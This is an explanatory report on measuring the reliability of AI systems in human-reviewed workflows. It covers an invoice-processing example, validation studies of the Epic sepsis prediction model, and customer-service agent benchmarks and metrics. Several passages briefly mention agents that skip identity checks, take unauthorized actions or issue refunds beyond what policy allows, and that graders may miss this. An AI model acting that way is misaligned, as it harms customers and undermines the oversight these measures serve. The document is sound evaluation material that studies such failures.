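# Measuring the reliability of AI systems in automated workflows with human review

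## What reliability means when software and people share a workflow

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function under stated conditions, over a stated period or number of tasks. Engineers have long applied the idea to microcircuits, jet engines and landing gear. Companies, hospitals and public agencies now need to apply it to workflows in which an AI system does most of the work and a person checks the result. Such a workflow can fail because a prediction is wrong, a step in a longer task goes wrong, the underlying computing service fails, or the person checking the result misses a mistake. Each kind of failure has its own measures, which count different things over different amounts of use, so it is hard to calculate a single figure for the whole workflow.

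### The parts of a reliability claim

NAVSEA's *Part Reliability*, a US Navy guide to electronic components, defines reliability in terms of performance, time and operating conditions. Performance means satisfactory operation against written criteria. Operating conditions for a microcircuit include temperature, humidity and vibration. For software that reads documents, they are the layouts, languages and scan quality.

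In *What is Reliability?*, a training presentation from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, Adams (2024) says the "item" in a reliability claim can be hardware, software, people, the interfaces between them, or any combination of these. The same definition can therefore cover both a language model and the clerk who checks its work. Adams's example of a complete claim is that a car's catalytic converter will perform its intended function without failure for 80,000 miles or eight years, under specified driving situations and with preventive maintenance, with a probability of 0.9999 and 95% confidence. People often quote only the probability and call that the reliability, but Adams objects that this omits the details needed to verify the claim.

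The period can be a stretch of time or a number of occasions. Adams separates clock data, such as the running hours of a jet engine, from demand data, such as the number of times a landing gear goes up or down. Demand data suits invoice-reading software, because what matters is how often it works when an invoice arrives, while clock data suits the server it runs on. Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted. Without it, readers of an incident list can't tell ten failures in a hundred invoices from ten in a million.

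Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure, which depends on the user's purpose. Adams gives the example of a photocopier that might have cracked glass, be out of toner, lack colour printing, not turn on or be in use by somebody else. For a person who needs one copy before a meeting, a copier in use is as bad as one that won't turn on, but a repair technician wouldn't log the wait as a fault. Similarly, if invoice software pays the right supplier the right amount three days late, some companies would record a failure and others would not.

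Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, combine these requirements into a "reliability triangle". They consider a claim about an AI system valid only if it comes with a failure definition, a specified operating envelope (the users, inputs and tools for which the claim holds) and documented evidence. Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly because an AI system, unlike a catalytic converter, can be updated while in service. If a company changes the prompt, the model, a tool or the workflow, Pan and colleagues want it to retest whatever the change affects.

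A system's reliability can depend heavily on its operating conditions. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) reports how an older machine-learning method performed on synthetic Spanish electricity bills. On layouts that had appeared in its training data, 91.86% of the values it extracted were correct, but on new layouts only 67.20% were. A buyer who saw only the higher figure would have been badly misled about how the method performs on new layouts. Gómez and Sánchez tested two general-purpose language models, since superseded, and their best setup reached an F1 score of 97.61%. F1 combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of values on the page that the model finds. The score is per field, and each invoice in their data had between 51 and 75 extractable fields, so the share of invoices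 with every field right could be much lower.

### Accuracy, safety and trust

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk, reproduces separate definitions of accuracy and reliability from international standards. Accuracy is how close results are to the true values. Reliability is the ability to work without failure for a given time under given conditions. An accuracy score on a test set can be evidence for a reliability claim, but only for conditions like those of the test.

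An average also hides the pattern of errors. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* about agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, using software tools and acting on the results. Suppose two agents each handle 95% of invoices correctly, but one fails only on credit notes and the other fails at random. With the first agent, the company can send every credit note to a person and let the rest through. It can't do this with the second, because the errors aren't confined to one type of invoice. The average also gives a formatting slip the same weight as a deleted file.

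Adams distinguishes reliability, which deals with any loss of the intended function, from safety, which deals with failures that create hazards. Invoice software that stops paying anyone is unreliable but mostly harmless for a day or so. Software that works exactly to specification can still be unsafe if the specification lets it pay into a bank account that a fraudster has substituted. Researchers differ on whether to count safety as part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as one dimension of an agent's reliability but leave it out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still average well. Pan and colleagues include unauthorized actions and privacy breaches in their definition of failure. Comparing two published reliability figures therefore requires checking which convention each one follows.

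Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, and it can be higher or lower than the system's record deserves. NIST describes trustworthiness as a social concept that includes security, transparency, privacy and fairness as well as reliability. Poor calibration, a mismatch between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, can cause misplaced trust. If a model assigns 80% confidence to answers that are right half the time, users who believe that figure will rely on the model too much.

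### An invoice workflow and four places it can fail

A fictional company receives 2,000 invoices a day. Software reads each invoice, extracts the supplier, amount, bank account and due date, compares them with the purchase order and prepares a payment. A clerk looks at the invoice beside the extracted values and either approves the entry or changes it, and the software then pays. A single clerk reviewing all the invoices in an eight-hour day has just over 14 seconds for each.

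The workflow has four layers. At the lowest, the model misreads a field and turns €1,350 into €7,350.

The agent's layer is the sequence of steps around that reading. Even when the amount is right, the agent may match the invoice to the wrong purchase order, or skip the duplicate check and prepare the same payment twice. Success at this layer can vary sharply between related tasks. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on accounting workpapers, the average pass rate on a strict check was 68.18% for accounts payable and 4.17% for accounts receivable.

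The service that runs the model can also fail. An outage is obvious because invoices pile up and someone calls. Silent degradation is harder to notice because the service keeps responding. For example, a configuration change might cut off every document after its first page, so totals on page two go missing. Engineers track outages with availability, the share of time or of requests for which a service responds as specified.

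At the top layer, the clerk can fail by approving the €7,350 or by "correcting" a figure that was right. *FinancialAuditBench* also had AI models review completed workpapers and fix any errors. Every reviewing model raised the average score, but some individual workpapers came out worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which human overseers also introduced inaccuracies and biases.

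A failure need not sit neatly in one layer. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure; the language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the wrong repair follows, although no component seems to have failed in isolation. (Their own scheme also has four levels but divides them differently, with model errors and service faults together on one level and an agent's unauthorized conduct on a level of its own.)

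### Counting what the clerk catches and spoils

Suppose on a typical day the machine gets 100 of the 2,000 invoices wrong. The clerk corrects 60 and approves the other 40. The clerk also wrongly changes 19 of the 1,900 that were right.

| | Machine wrong | Machine right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk changes the entry | 60 | 19 | 79 |
| Clerk approves the entry | 40 | 1,881 | 1,921 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

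The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer stops or corrects, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false-change rate is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or alters, here 19 out of 1,900, or 1%. Of the clerk's 79 changes, 60 (76%) are right.

Medical statistics has older names for these quantities, and much AI research uses them. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman et al., 2021) defines sensitivity as the share of people with a disease who test positive, specificity as the share of people without it who test negative, and positive predictive value as the share of positive results that are correct. If the clerk is the test and a machine error is the disease, sensitivity is the catch rate (60%), specificity is 100% minus the false-change rate (99%), and positive predictive value is the 76%.

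These figures can differ so widely for the same test that an advertisement could truthfully quote a high one and leave out the others. Monaghan and colleagues give the example of a blood-and-ultrasound measure for prostate cancer, used in 2,162 men. It flagged 489 of the 499 men who had clinically significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%. It cleared only 263 of the 1,663 who did not, a specificity of 16%, and 26% of the men it flagged had the disease.

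Positive predictive value also depends on how common errors are. If *p* is the machine's error rate, *c* the clerk's catch rate and *f* the false-change rate, then

positive predictive value = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the company installs a better model that gets only 20 invoices a day wrong, an error rate of 1% instead of 5%. The clerk still catches 60% of the errors, which is 12, and still wrongly changes 1% of the 1,980 correct entries, which is about 20. Only 12 of about 32 changes are now right, or 38%. A manager who watched only this percentage would conclude that the clerk's skill had collapsed, though it has not changed. At these rates, most of the clerk's changes are mistakes whenever the model makes fewer than about 33 errors a day.

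The calculation assumes that the clerk's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when errors become rarer. Monaghan and colleagues treat both as stable for most purposes but acknowledge that they can change with prevalence in practice. The assumption is less safe for a person than for a blood test. A clerk has more reason to look closely when one invoice in twenty contains an error than when one in a hundred does, and Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poor at staying vigilant through long periods of passive monitoring.

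The catch rate is also difficult to measure in practice. The company's log contains the 79 changes, and a supervisor could check all of them in an afternoon. But in the log, the 40 errors that the clerk approved look the same as the 1,881 correct entries. To measure the catch rate, someone has to determine whether the invoices that nobody questioned are correct, or at least check a sample of them.

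### Independence

Two events are independent if one occurring does not change the probability of the other. Many reliability calculations depend on this condition, as does the common intuition that two checks are better than one.

If a second clerk who also catches 60% of the machine's errors reviews the same invoices, the benefit depends on how often both clerks miss the same errors. The first clerk missed 40 of the 100 errors. If the two clerks' misses are independent, the second will catch about 24 of those 40. But if most of the 40 come from scans too faint to read properly, the second clerk might catch only 5 of them, along with 55 of the 60 that the first clerk had already found. The second clerk's catch rate is 60% in both cases, so only a comparison of the two clerks on the same invoices would show how much the extra check adds. Failures that occur together more often than their separate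 rates predict are called dependent failures. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without support for independence.

The clerk and the machine are hardly independent either, because both work from the same scan and the clerk sees the machine's answer before forming a view. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) observes that two people in identical positions may differ in whether they form a judgment on their own or through the system, and that a person's value as an independent check often depends on this. One known remedy, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is to require the reviewer's own judgment before showing the recommendation. That would be hard to do at 14 seconds per invoice.

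### Approving, monitoring and auditing

The phrase "human in the loop" covers several different jobs. Baum and Laux distinguish them causally, by asking whether the process can produce its result without the person. They call the invoice clerk a gate, because no payment leaves without the clerk's approval, even when approval is routine. If the software instead pays every invoice at five o'clock unless the clerk stops it, the clerk is a switch, able to prevent a payment but not necessary for one. This arrangement is usually called "on the loop". An auditor who samples last week's payments comes too late for either role and can only change how the company handles future invoices. To prevent an error, a person must be able to act before the result takes effect. A clerk who reviews the whole day's batch at half past four, before the five o'clock payment run, can still do so.

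If the clerk is ill for a day, a workflow that needs the clerk's approval pays none of the 2,000 invoices, while one that the clerk only monitors pays all of them, including the 100 wrong ones.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a typical weakness of each arrangement. Approval gives the most control but is slow, and when volume is high, reviewers start approving without checking properly. Monitoring is more efficient, but it depends on attention, which fades. Reviewing aggregate results works at any volume but reveals harm to individuals late. The same work recommends combining the three according to the stakes, so the invoice company might require approval for payments above €10,000, monitor smaller ones and audit a sample every month.

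The arrangement also determines what the person can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in one of its details. A clerk who approves "2,000 payments, total €3.1 million" with one click cannot spot a misread digit. The clerk's 60% catch rate applies to comparing each invoice with the extracted values at 14 seconds apiece, and the company could not assume the same rate for a clerk watching a dashboard. For an auditor, the company would also need to know how long each error went undetected, because the money leaves the account before the audit.

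## A hospital sepsis alert and the measures for a prediction model

Anyone can look at an invoice to check whether the invoice software misread an amount. A forecast is harder to check because the event has not happened yet, and what people do next may decide whether it happens at all. Hospitals face this difficulty with software that warns of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*), and early treatment saves lives.

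Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The first version is a logistic regression, a formula that weighs items in a patient's record and turns them into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score several times an hour and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Unlike the invoice clerk, doctors and nurses are already watching the cases themselves, so a doctor may notice a patient the model misses, or may notice a patient hours before the alert.

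### An outside test in Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, who had 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. The study based its definition of sepsis on SEP-1, a federal quality measure that identifies sepsis by signs of inflammation throughout the body together with organ dysfunction. By that definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%.

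The hospital used an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. At that threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. The remaining 6,128 alerts were false, so the positive predictive value was 12%, or about seven false alerts for every true one.

Accuracy alone would have hidden most of this. The model classified about 80% of the hospitalizations correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would have been right 93% of the time, because most patients do not have sepsis.

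The researchers' main measure was AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model scored 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's internal documentation had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considered it imprecise to identify sepsis from billing codes alone, as Epic had done.

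### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of patients without sepsis who trigger a false alarm, at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting as half.

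Suppose two patients with sepsis scored 8 and 4, and three without it scored 5, 3 and 2. Pairing each patient with sepsis with each patient without it gives six pairs. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. In Michigan, the model would have ordered about 63 of every 100 such pairs correctly, compared with 50 expected by chance.

Only the order of the scores matters here. If every score doubled, the AUROC would stay the same. It therefore can't show whether a stated risk of 40% really means 40%, which is a question of calibration. The usual way to measure calibration is to sort patients into bins by predicted risk and compare each bin's average prediction with what happened:

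calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |*p*ᵦ − *o*ᵦ|

For each bin *b*, *n*ᵦ is the number of patients in it, *p*ᵦ their average predicted risk and *o*ᵦ the share who developed sepsis. *N* is the total number of patients. Suppose a model gives 80 patients a risk of 10% and another 20 a risk of 40%, and sepsis develops in 4 of the 80 (5%) and 6 of the 20 (30%). The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. The result depends on the choice of bins, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out within a wide bin.

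The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting sepsis as 1 and no sepsis as 0. A lower score is better. A patient with a predicted risk of 40% adds (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 to the total if they developed sepsis and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if they didn't. The average over all 100 patients is 0.084. The table compares this model with three others that make predictions for the same patients.

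| Risk given to the 80 | Risk given to the 20 | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.084 |
| 5% | 30% | 0.72 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.292 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.090 |

The model in the third row ranks patients exactly as well as the first two, but its risks are far too high. The model in the last row gives everyone the average risk, so it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help clinicians choose whom to examine. Its Brier score is still low, because low scores are easy to get when the outcome is rare. In the Michigan data, a model that gave every patient the average risk of 6.6% would have scored 0.062. A Brier score therefore needs to be compared with the score of such a baseline.

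The same caution applies to calibration error. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of a revised version of Epic's model with three definitions of sepsis, using 198,494 hospital encounters in the Mass General Brigham system. SEP-1 had the highest AUROC, at 0.94, but also the highest calibration error, at 0.07. For Sepsis-3, the definition the hospitals had used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89 and the error was 0.05. That error is larger than the proportion of encounters that involved sepsis by that definition, which was only 2.9%. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

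A hospital that only wants a list of its ten highest-risk patients can tolerate poor calibration. Calibration matters more when software acts on the probability itself, for instance when an agent's confidence in an answer determines whether a person reviews it.

### Thresholds, prevalence and change over time

Epic disputed the Michigan findings in a statement. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. Epic said that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms for ward doctors and nurses, and that each health system has to tune the model before using it.

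Epic was right that the threshold matters, and hospitals choose different ones. Aquino, in *CAP Today*, a magazine for pathologists, describes a hospital that used 6 in its emergency department and 8 on its wards. But raising the threshold would have lowered the sensitivity below 33%, and it could not have changed the AUROC, which covers every threshold. A higher threshold can also delay warnings. The trade publication EHRIntelligence reported a comparison in which clinicians had acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher thresholds.

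Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Wong and colleagues had reported the same 183 patients, who had not received antibiotics in time, as evidence that the model added little, because they made up 7% of the sepsis cases. Staff would have had to deal with alerts for about 38 patients to find each of the 183. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to check an alert and what happens to patients nobody checks, and AUROC measures neither.

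As with the clerk's corrections, the share of alerts that are true also depends on prevalence. At the Michigan sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83%, about 4% of alerts would be true in a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, and about 33% where 20% do. The model's own performance can also vary between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research in which the first version performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern within one hospital system. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, the revised model's AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly all patients are very ill and therefore harder to tell apart by score.

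Hospital practice also changes over the years. Suppose an emergency department starts to order a lactate test, normally used when doctors suspect sepsis, for everyone who arrives with a fever. A model that had learned to raise its score when the test was ordered would now give higher scores to patients who are no sicker than before. Dutta and colleagues calculated their model's performance for each week of a five-and-a-half-month study and found no drift. This is reassuring about the model's ranking of patients over a short period, but both weekly measures depend on that ranking, so they would miss a rise in everybody's score, which could produce many more alerts.

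### Warnings that come after the doctor's suspicion

Timing made a larger difference to the first version's results than any of these factors. Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 hospitalizations at the same Michigan hospital and varied only which scores they counted. When they included every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87 and sensitivity was 79%. When they included only scores up to the time the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and sensitivity to 38%.

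The third calculation also left out scores recorded after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. The AUROC was then 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and sensitivity was 20%. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

Kamran and colleagues attribute this pattern to label leakage, in which a model's inputs contain traces of the answer. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score goes up, and if the patient later meets the definition of sepsis, this counts as a successful prediction even though the doctor already suspected it. The drop may also occur because the record holds fewer test results early in a stay, which gives any model less to work with. Under either explanation, the model is less useful to a hospital that wants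 earlier warnings. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the first version in two county emergency departments and found a median lead time of zero minutes.

### How treatment changes the record

Acting on an alert can also make a correct warning look like a mistake. Sepsis-3 defines sepsis as a suspected infection with a measured worsening of organ function. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient's organ function never worsens, the patient never meets the definition, and the record shows a false alarm.

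Suppose that, without treatment, 30 patients on a ward would develop sepsis. The model flags 100 patients, including 20 of those 30. If nobody responds to the alerts, the model's positive predictive value is 20% and its sensitivity is 67%. Now suppose that staff respond quickly and prevent 8 of the 20 cases. Only 12 of the 100 alerts now look correct, and only 22 patients develop sepsis. Positive predictive value falls to 12% and sensitivity to 55%, even though the model is the same and the hospital has made better use of it.

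The bias can also run the other way. Researchers who use Sepsis-3 infer a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to place those orders can therefore help the patient qualify as a sepsis case, and the alert is then counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, since the hospitals they studied were using the alerts at the time. The rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the revised model was introduced, which is some reassurance, but these hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model. The definition also leaves out anyone who never received cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whom both the model and the doctors missed would not count as a miss, much as the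 invoice errors that the clerk approved are missing from the company's log.

One remedy is to run the model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did, storing its scores without showing them to anyone. This removes the alert's influence, but doctors still treat patients on their own initiative, so some of the illness the model predicted will never appear in the record.

### The revised model

Epic released the second version in 2022. It replaces the single formula with a combination of many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. According to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it as of August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

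The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted the model locally. For each system, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% | 0.82 |
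| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% | 0.92 |

At every site, the revised model did better than the original, whose AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The revised model also largely passed the test that the original had failed in Michigan. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. The evidence from Mass General Brigham is a little more mixed. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance before clinical recognition, but for Sepsis-3 the model's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

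No single threshold would suit all four hospital systems, since the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases in Michigan was less than half the one that caught 60% at Emory. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and the lowest rate of false alarms among patients without sepsis, but it did not have the highest positive predictive value. Sepsis was so rare there that four out of five flagged patients did not have it.

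The table omits patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available. The researchers excluded them because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, and counting them as missed would reduce the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

### From flagged patients to individual alerts

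Most of these figures treat a whole hospital stay as one case and use the patient's highest score, but staff have to deal with the alerts one at a time. In a 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues measured the revised model both ways on 31,951 hospitalizations. Per patient, the AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. When they checked every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

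Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, but for everyone else they took the highest score of the whole stay. The method therefore does not count false alerts from earlier in a sepsis patient's stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which gives the model less time to raise a false alarm about them.

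Their hourly result is probably low for a hospital that has tuned the model, because they tested it without local adjustment. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the AUROC for individual scores was between 0.75 and 0.85 for predicting sepsis within the next 12 hours. Even so, staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis in that time.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce this burden. Wong and colleagues calculated that muting for eight hours after each alert would substantially reduce the total number of alerts, but the remaining alerts would be no more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that the same eight-hour rule lowered the AUROC in their data to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later warnings for patients who went on to develop sepsis. The operating conditions for any claim about the model's reliability therefore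 include the hospital's alert settings.

### Whether anyone acted

Two hospitals with identical scores, thresholds and patients would have identical figures on every measure described so far, even if a nurse at one examined each flagged patient within ten minutes and staff at the other closed the alerts without acting on them. To tell the hospitals apart, a researcher would need to know who saw each alert, how soon someone examined the patient, whether treatment changed, and whether it would have changed anyway.

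The evaluations of the revised model can't show how its alerts affect deaths or other outcomes. At Mass General Brigham and in the hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, the model ran silently, so staff had no alerts to act on. Wong and colleagues did their 2026 study in hospitals with live alerts, but they did not design it to measure these effects.

Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests patients did better because of an alert based on Epic's model. In that study, Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert and reported 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis afterward. But they used billing codes to identify the sepsis patients, and a hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will also find milder cases. Including those cases would lower the death rate even if the alert saved nobody.

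## Customer-service agents and the measures for repeated runs

Unlike the sepsis model, which produces a score and leaves the decision to doctors and nurses, a customer-service agent acts on its own, for example by cancelling a booking or issuing a refund. It may also handle the same request correctly once and wrongly the next time, even at settings meant to remove randomness. A company can't learn much from a single test run, so researchers run each task several times. The way they combine the results can change which agent looks better.

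### A simulated customer and a database

τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") is a widely used test of such agents. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched it in June 2024. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. The agent talks to this customer, uses tools to look up and change records in a database, and has to follow a written policy. The original test had two settings, an airline and an online shop.

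In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the agent should refuse and propose cancelling and rebooking instead.

At the end of the conversation, a program compares the database with the final state specified for the task. The agent passes if the two match, whatever steps it took. This makes grading quick and repeatable, but it ignores much of the agent's behavior. An agent that skips the identity check and then makes the right change will pass. An agent that does nothing will also pass if the right response was to refuse the request and leave the booking alone.

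### Succeeding every time or at least once

pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. pass@k is the probability that it succeeds on at least one of them. If the agent's chance of success on a single attempt is *p*, then

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Researchers don't know *p*, so they estimate both quantities from *n* runs of the task, of which *c* succeeded, and then average over the tasks:

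estimated pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs. The five runs form ten pairs, and six of those pairs contain only successes, so the estimated pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, which is too high on average because it allows the same successful run to count twice. The estimated pass@2 is 100% because every pair includes a success.

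Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same eight and fails the other two. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

As with the two invoice agents described earlier, the company could send Agent A's two problem requests to its staff, but Agent B could fail on any customer's request.

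Agent B is the better choice if someone can recognize a failed attempt and try again. For example, a programmer can run tests on several versions of a piece of code and keep one that works, so pass@k suits this use. Retrying helps an airline much less once the agent has cancelled the wrong flight.

The last row of the table is outcome consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues use. It is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

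Agent B's score of 0.36 is calculated as if its true success rate were known. With five runs per task, its measured score would average about 0.49, because a short series of runs often looks more uniform than the agent is. Even an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would average 0.2. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

Older scores were also calculated with a faulty formula. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard for the study by Rabanser and colleagues, the study's original formula gave zero to every task whose runs did not all succeed or all fail. Under the corrected formula, a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36.

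### Twelve metrics in four groups

For the final version of their study, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a general-assistant test that requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions, and the researchers then changed the conditions and tested the models again. They calculated twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

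Four metrics measure consistency. Besides outcome consistency, two compare the agent's actions from run to run, one by their mix and the other by their sequence. Suppose an agent looks up a booking, searches for flights, cancels the old flight and books a new one, and in another run it does the first two steps in the opposite order. The mix of actions is identical, so the mix score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits in a list of four steps, so the sequence score is 0.5. Princeton's *Methodology* limits both comparisons to successful runs, since failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons. The fourth metric, resource consistency, falls as cost, time and the number of calls vary more between runs. If each typically varied by a quarter of its average, the score would be about 0.78.

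Three metrics measure robustness, by dividing accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy and capping the result at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The researchers changed three things:

- **Wording.** GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, paraphrased each request five times in the style of a hurried customer, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- **Tool faults.** The test software interfered with 20% of tool calls, mostly with timeouts, server errors, usage limits and network failures.
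- **Formats.** The software renamed fields and rearranged the data that tools returned, so that a departure at "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM".

For the three predictability metrics, the researchers asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They compared the ratings with the results, using the calibration, AUROC and Brier measures from the sepsis studies. They subtracted the calibration error and the Brier score from 1 so that higher values are better.

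For the two safety metrics, GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for violations, such as a refund larger than the customer had paid. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. Each task with a violation gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for its worst one, and the harm score is 1 minus the average of these weights.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the unweighted average of three scores, one each for consistency, robustness and predictability. For consistency, they average outcome, actions and resources, after combining the two action metrics so that actions don't count double. For robustness, they average all three metrics. For predictability, they use only the Brier score, because it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

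Safety has its own score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

The researchers keep the safety score out of the overall average, because averaging could hide rare disasters, and treat any fall in the score as a breach of a hard constraint. But the safety score is also an average, so an agent that commits a violation of the worst kind in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that makes minor slips in 4% of tasks. A company would need to look at compliance and harm separately to tell the two agents apart.

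### How the 15 agents scored

The table gives the lowest and highest scores on the dashboard.

| Group | Metric | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| | Mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| | Order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| | Resources | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| | AUROC | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| | Brier | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
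| | Formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| | Paraphrases | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Safety | Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| | Harm | 0.39 | 0.88 |

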